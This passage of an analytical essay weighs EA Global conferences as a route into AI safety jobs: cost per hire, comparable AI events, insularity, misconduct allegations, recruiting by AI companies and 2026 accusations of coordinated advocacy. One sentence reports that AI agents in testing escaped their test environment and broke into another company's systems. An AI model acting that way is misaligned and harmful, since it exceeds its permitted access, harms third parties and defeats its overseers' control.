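| 10 | $1,357,000 | $543,000 | $271,000 |
| 40 | $339,000 | $136,000 | $68,000 |
| 100 | $136,000 | $54,000 | $27,000 |

The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, and the published evidence rules out neither. If a funder would pay up to $100,000 for one more person in a useful job, the conference would need about 14 additional hires to justify its cost through hiring alone. If a quarter of all hires were additional, it would need about 54 hires in total, or one for every 30 attendees. This is possible, but 54 is a lot compared with the roughly 315 people that new jobs added to CEA's count in 2025 across all of its programmes.

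The percentage is harder to estimate than the number of hires. An engineer who says she would never have heard of her employer without the conference might still have found a similar job a few months later. In that case, the conference saved her a few months rather than giving the field a whole career. The employer might also have hired the next candidate on its list. The field would then gain only the difference between the two candidates, unless the other one filled another vacancy that would have stayed empty.

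The table also assigns the entire cost of the conference to jobs, as if grants, donations and advice were worth nothing. The cost per additional AI safety hire depends on how much of the conference's cost is assigned to AI safety. If half of 40 hires were in AI safety and a quarter of those were additional, each additional hire would cost $271,000 with the whole cost assigned to AI safety, or $136,000 with half.

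The $850 may also leave out overheads such as staff salaries, which CEA put at about a quarter extra in 2023. If so, the total rises to about $1.7 million. The total also excludes attendees' time, about 4,000 days altogether, many of which they would otherwise have spent on useful work.

Base's points suggest a lower cost per job. At EAGx events a point cost about $1,219 and a job was worth 20 points, so the equivalent of one job cost about $24,000. But most of these points may not have come from jobs, because his scale counts 20 people who each have one inspiring conversation as much as one person who starts work. If such conversations usually come to nothing, the true cost per job would probably be several times higher.

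People also disagree about how valuable a hire is. A commenter under Bergal's article guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and so would put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from its members' own research. If the first commenter is right, a conference that helps experienced people change jobs this year is worth more than one that inspires students to begin a PhD.

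Zach and Oscar acknowledged that CEA still had to improve its evaluation to judge its cost-effectiveness and the return on additional spending. In January 2026 CEA hired Rory Fenton as director of strategy to lead this work. The most useful thing he could publish about EA Global would be a count of attendees who took new jobs within two years, by cause area, alongside the same count for people who were admitted but did not attend.

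### Gatherings devoted to AI

A funder who cares only about AI safety could also pay for events devoted solely to it. Bergal's team does, and its grantees include The Curve and the organisation behind the Alignment Workshops, as well as CEA.

The Curve is an annual conference in Berkeley run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a few hundred people there, including AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. The conference's founder, Rachel Weinberg, came from the same background as many EA Global attendees. She had started an effective altruism group at her university and helped run retreats before organising her own events.

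Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls that the first edition of The Curve brought together people worried about AI and people who wanted to speed it up. The second focused more on bringing together people from San Francisco and Washington. By the third, in 2026, the subject had become so sensitive that most sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Pariser saw a panel on whether anyone could stop AI systems from building better versions of themselves, and a debate on whether to slow AI development through legislation or mainly through liability and insurance.

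The Alignment Workshops, organised by the research group FAR.AI, are more technical. The *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) took place on 2 and 3 March, after earlier workshops in cities such as Singapore, Vienna and New Orleans. It brought together leading machine learning researchers from industry, universities and government to discuss how to test AI systems, understand their inner workings and regulate them. Marius Hobbhahn spoke at the workshop. Conversations were off the record unless a participant agreed otherwise.

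| | EA Global | The Curve | Alignment Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who act on the movement's ideas, in any cause area | People with influence over AI or opinions about it, including opponents | Established machine learning researchers, with some people from government |
| Main purpose | Helping attendees find jobs, staff, funding and advice | Getting people who disagree about AI to talk | Discussing research on the risks of advanced AI |
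| What an AI safety beginner could gain | Meetings with employers and people at a similar stage | A view of the policy debate, if she could get in | Detailed knowledge of current research, if she could get in |
| What an employer could gain | Many possible candidates, most of them unknown to the organisation | Contact with policymakers and funders | Contact with senior researchers who mostly have jobs |

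The last two rows are inferences from who attends. An organisation that wants to hire a well-known researcher away from a university would probably do better at an Alignment Workshop, where a far larger share of attendees could do the job. An organisation looking for a junior engineer has more candidates to choose from at EA Global. The Curve also had sessions on funding for nonprofits, so a founder with a good plan might find money there as easily as at EA Global, and from people who already understood the problem.

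Neither Pariser nor Mowshowitz counted hires or grants, and confidentiality rules make individual cases harder to report, so these events cannot be fairly compared with EA Global on cost per hire. These events and EA Global may also depend on each other, since a student who gets her first advice at EA Global could speak at an Alignment Workshop five years later.

Bergal's list of projects she would like to see more of includes larger events specifically on AI risk that welcome newcomers, "similar to EAG". She has funded all three kinds of event, and evidently thinks the field still has too few places where beginners can meet the people who might hire them.

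## Objections to conferences as a route into AI safety careers

More places for beginners to meet employers would not satisfy critics who think such meetings are a bad way to fill jobs.

### Hiring people one already knows

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field has closed itself off. It says that AI safety's funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, and may mistake a shared opinion for the truth. It quotes Alex Altair, an independent AI safety researcher who had to vet applicants for a new team called Dovetail. He said it was "so much easier" to judge someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, is also Transformer's main funder.

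One of its examples is mechanistic interpretability, research into the inner workings of AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this research misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. A newcomer at EA Global who hears about it in half of her meetings could easily take its popularity as evidence that it works. Yet Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work when the article appeared.

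A 2022 forum post, *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, asked how many physicists share a house with the person who evaluates their grant applications. It listed large funders that took no general applications, including Open Philanthropy, which expected to find most projects by searching and networking. It also criticised employers for assuming that only members of the movement could believe in their mission. The author, who had joined the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as an outsider, was least confident in the claim that the movement relied on connections more than other communities do.

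Critics make a similar complaint about the career funnel, the sequence of courses, groups, conferences and mentoring programmes that leads newcomers towards AI safety jobs, with fewer people at each step. A small circle of donors pays for many of these steps. Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer found it nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and policy, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Thirteen people can't represent everyone who tries, and some of the difficulty comes from the work itself, but these people had earlier career changes to compare it with.

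Recruiting through conferences may also favour people from certain backgrounds. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told AFP that effective altruism's reliance on numbers appeals more to engineers and entrepreneurs than to humanities graduates, according to The Standard. A commenter under *Solidarity for those rejected from EA Global* thought that one of CEA's admissions questions, whether the conference would help with an applicant's decisions, correlated with education and with promise in the careers the movement favours. If so, employers at these conferences will mostly meet people like their existing staff, even if they judge everyone they meet fairly.

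The best defence of hiring through connections is that they provide information about candidates. In a comment under *Try working on something random with someone cool*, someone who had hired a lot of people within several weeks said they had managed it only by asking colleagues who they had worked with and would recommend, which the commenter called "the only cheat code I know". But these recommendations rested on months of shared work, so they are a better argument for internships than for half-hour meetings.

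A work test, in which candidates attempt a sample of the job, can correct a first impression. In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, a hiring manager reports typically learning most from watching someone try a task as close as possible to the real one, and describes once assessing a therapist for a grant by talking through a few typical problems with her. But a test helps only the candidates who get to take it. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and a manager has met five of them at EA Global. If she tests those five and 20 of the other 195, the applicants she met are nearly ten times as likely to be tested.

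A conference makes hiring more open if the employer would otherwise have asked her friends, because strangers can book meetings with her, but less open if she would otherwise have advertised widely and tested everyone, because strangers who stay at home then have a worse chance. Altair's remark and the 2022 post suggest that many in the field would have asked their friends, so the conferences have probably made hiring somewhat more open. The field does seem insular, but the shared houses and the small number of funders are more likely causes than a gathering of over a thousand people.

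### Disagreement and power between attendees

The 2022 post also argued that close connections discourage criticism, because people find it harder to notice mistakes in the views of someone they like, and harder still to point them out. It gave the example of a member who had created a separate forum persona for negative comments.

At a conference, a researcher may be talking to someone who controls funding. If she plans to apply for a grant next month, she has good reason not to tell the grantmaker over lunch that his favourite project is worthless. But meeting him also gives her a chance to argue with him, which an application form would not, and some grantmakers would be impressed by a good objection. Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers more often withhold such criticism or voice it. Transformer's sources generally thought that people in the field handled conflicts of interest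 in good faith, though the close ties between funders, researchers and companies still look bad from outside.

A more serious objection is that the imbalance of power can discourage people from speaking openly about misconduct. In early 2023, TIME reported on seven women connected to effective altruism who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Many of them would speak only anonymously because they feared reprisals in a movement where so few people and organisations controlled the best jobs. A few months before the report, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at the movement's conferences, wrote that men controlled most of the access to funding and opportunities.

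Two of the accounts begin at conferences. One woman said she met a man at an EA conference who became her boyfriend. After they separated, she accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Another was an undergraduate when a speaker at a conference linked to the movement asked her to dinner, after she was one of the few students to answer his maths questions correctly. He had held significant roles at two organisations, and soon suggested that she join his polyamorous relationship. She agreed, but came to feel she was being drawn into a cult. TIME does not report misconduct at the conference in either case, but the second account shows how a senior person can use the same conversation to spot talent and to look for a partner.

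Julia Wise, who worked on community wellbeing at CEA, told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was to blame for a problem found throughout society, and said it was hard to tell how the movement's rate compared with that elsewhere. After the article was published, CEA's community health team said it had already acted on some of the cases described, for instance by banning the accused from its spaces, and had not known about others.

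Wise's figure does not measure how safe the conferences are, because it covers the whole movement and some people never report anything. In the discussion that followed, a woman with seven years in the movement said she often could not tell whether a man who suggested coffee wanted to discuss research or flirt. CEA's current code of conduct addresses this confusion by forbidding the use of scheduled meetings for romantic purposes. But that rule does not cover informal gatherings, where Gopalakrishnan said men had pressed her to join polyamorous relationships, or private homes, where some of the more serious incidents in TIME's report allegedly took place.

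The accounts support the claim that a person with few alternative employers has more to lose by refusing or reporting someone influential, though they don't show that EA Global is more dangerous than other professional conferences. CEA can ban an offender from its events, but the person harmed would still have few other places to apply. Employers could help by keeping anyone with a personal interest in a candidate out of the hiring decision.

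### Moving people out of other causes

Dylan Matthews complained in 2015 that effective altruism, which began with global poverty, was turning to AI. Since then, 80,000 Hours, one of the main organisations that guide people's careers, has shifted its focus to helping people make AI go well. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, its web programme director argued that the web team should keep teaching the ideas of effective altruism and encouraging readers to join the community. This was a personal view, but it shapes the team's strategy. Someone looking for general careers advice could therefore read about AI first, then join the movement, and then arrive at a conference where AI employers are easy to find.

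People who move into AI safety don't always find a place in it. *Is EA's AI safety work leaving impact on the table* recounts its author's attempt to combine animal advocacy with AI. The author was delighted to find a hackathon on this, and later had a fellowship, a product and invitations to speak about it. The rejections began when the author applied for further training, and two came from the same series of introductory AI safety courses.

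Drawing people from other causes may harm those causes more than it helps AI safety. If one manager leaves an animal charity with ten staff, the charity loses a tenth of its workforce. If she then becomes one more applicant to a programme as selective as Harvard, AI safety may gain almost nothing. An experienced security engineer whom several AI safety groups want to hire would probably add more to the field, and may have had less to offer the charity.

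The natural reply is that people change their minds for good reasons. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who came to share the movement's interest in AI, told AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously even today. If the arguments are sound, a conference that exposes people to them serves its purpose. Its organisers would have a problem only if attendees switched for the money but believed the arguments had persuaded them, and attendees may not know which was the real reason.

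There is little evidence that a weekend conference changes many people's minds about AI. The Melbourne study found no significant change in attendees' views on AI risk compared with non-attendees', though it was too small to rule out a modest effect. People are probably drawn to AI safety more by funding, vacancies and years of reading and conversation. Conferences make it easier for them to move into the field, which matters most to small charities that can't easily replace staff who leave.

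### AI companies at the careers fair

Members of the movement helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers of AI should control its development. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, points out the irony that by creating more companies and more competition, they probably sped AI up. If this is right, sending those companies more talented staff could make the problem worse.

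Members of the movement have argued for years about whether to promote jobs at leading AI companies. One forum contributor wanted the movement's organisations to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, which the contributor thought had behaved too badly, and too publicly, to deserve free publicity. The contributor mainly criticised the 80,000 Hours job board but also named the organisation fair at EA Global. Another member wanted to stigmatise work at all the leading AI companies, including Anthropic.

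A recruiter who had staffed Google DeepMind's table at two EA Globals described promoting alignment jobs there, but also answering questions about jobs on making models more capable if visitors asked. 80,000 Hours made a roughly similar distinction when it continued to list particular jobs at OpenAI while telling readers that it did not necessarily recommend others there.

Hiring for safety jobs can also help a company recruit for other roles. Fortune (2024) described the chance to do right by humanity as a lure in recruitment. An engineer who would never join a reckless company may join one with a respected safety team, and then work on its most capable model. So limiting a company's table to safety jobs would not stop the conference from helping it fill other roles.

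One argument for working at AI companies is access. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to study the most advanced models. They are only partly right, because some employees have little more access than academics. Staff can also put pressure on their employers. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter calling on the government to slow the automation of AI development, according to The Stanford Review, a student publication. Far fewer employees would have been there to sign it if everyone who worried about AI had refused to work at these companies.

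Companies can also silence or redirect their safety staff. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

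Defenders sometimes say that if an attendee turns down a job at an AI company, someone else will take it. That may excuse her for taking a job on model capabilities, since the company would have built the model anyway. But by the same reasoning, she adds little by taking a safety job if another good candidate would have done the work. The argument for joining a company is strongest when she would push for caution and the next candidate would not, but she can only guess at that before she starts.

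No published figures show how many attendees AI companies have hired, or for which roles, so nobody can tell whether EA Global has made these companies safer or only helped them hire. The organisers could reasonably limit exhibitors to recruiting for safety and security jobs, and tell attendees about the criticisms of each company. This would require little of the organisers and help attendees make a better-informed choice, though someone who joins a safety team could still move to another team later.

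### The charge of coordination in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

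The Trump administration blamed effective altruism for the alarm. Its leading voices were targeting the movement by 15 September, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) covered an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", although he says he is not part of the effective altruism movement. A memo that circulated in the White House called the movement's ideology globalist and sectarian, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

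The accusation predates these events. Roytburg (2025) reported in November that David Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a network he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Stanford Review published a much more detailed version, arguing that effective altruists had used the OpenAI incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown.

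Part of the article's evidence is that Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at EA Global in 2016. Guidelight is one of two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. The article also traces shared donors, past jobs, a marriage and former romantic relationships among people at other organisations. These links differ greatly as evidence.

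| Evidence in The Stanford Review | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley spoke at EA Global in 2016 | Hedley knew the movement and had a chance to meet others in it | Whom Hedley met, and whether they planned anything ten years later |
| Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director, received $17.9 million from FTX's fund | FTX's fund liked Longview's work | Any connection with Hedley, who was a director there in 2024–25, after FTX had collapsed |
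| Several of the organisations share donors | The donors care about the same risks | Whether a donor asked for a particular policy |
| The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and allies shared the post within 15 minutes | Coxon planned the publicity, and others may have known about it | Whether anyone planned more than one announcement |
| Two nonprofits gave the letter organisational support | People worked together on the letter and said so | Whether they were also part of a larger, hidden plan |

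If attending the same conference counts as a link between two people, the 2016 conference, with over 1,000 attendees, created about half a million links, mostly between people who never spoke. The same method would put Peter Thiel in the network because he spoke at the 2013 summit, though he later rejected the pessimism of the AI safety group he had funded. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican searched for connections in a far larger collection. In a field this small, enough material will connect almost any two people.

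The Stanford Review looked only at people who campaigned for a slowdown. A fairer test would also count the conference and donor links of AI safety researchers who did not campaign for one. If both groups had the same links, those links could not explain the campaign.

Attendance at the same conference is still relevant evidence. CEA designs these events to help people meet, trust each other and work together later, and it would be strange to claim that they succeed at this but have no effect on politics. Two people who met in 2016 could organise a letter more quickly in 2026 than two strangers could. However, a critic who claims that they coordinated would need messages, drafts, budgets or testimony from a participant, and one who claims that they did so improperly would also need evidence that they hid it or broke a rule.

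Speakers' remarks at an event can be more informative than the list of attendees. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a 2017 talk to an effective altruism forum by Jason Matheny, who later ran the research organisation RAND. He said that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. An unnamed former defence official accused him of placing people who shared his views on AI in government. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The talk shows that a speaker urged members to seek influence, but it was hardly a secret, and many professions give their members the same advice.

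Some of the advocacy is just as open. *Welcome to July*, a newsletter from the local group Effective Altruism SF, gave readers a script for asking elected officials to support a global pause in frontier AI development. Other work has been less visible. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that many of the field's leading figures speak at EA conferences, share donors and influence AI policy, often in closed meetings. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the field had relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals and neglected its public image. Critics can fairly object to that secrecy without believing there is a single plan behind it.

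The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He answered it in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* with the movement's record on poverty, including GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a strong reply to people who call effective altruism worthless or sinister, but it is irrelevant to whether some members of the movement coordinated a campaign about AI.

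Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP that effective altruism's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that the movement should explain itself better and use the attention to open up. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He said it was now large enough to influence the world. At the New York conference, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, rejected the idea that the movement was monolithic, saying members could interpret their shared values differently.

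These answers are evidence against the movement being centrally controlled, but they don't rule out cooperation among a few dozen of its members. Such cooperation needs no leader, and the letter's organisers openly acknowledged it. The evidence supports a loose network whose members know each other, share funders and sometimes campaign together, but it doesn't show that they engineered the events of that summer. Even The Stanford Review accepted that their recommendations might reduce existential risk.

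The accusation may matter to job seekers whether or not it is true. Speaker lists and forum accounts are public, and a critic has already used a ten-year-old talk as evidence. A civil servant who wants to work on AI policy under this administration now has a reason to avoid EA Global, and the AI safety groups there could miss the kind of outsider they most need to meet.
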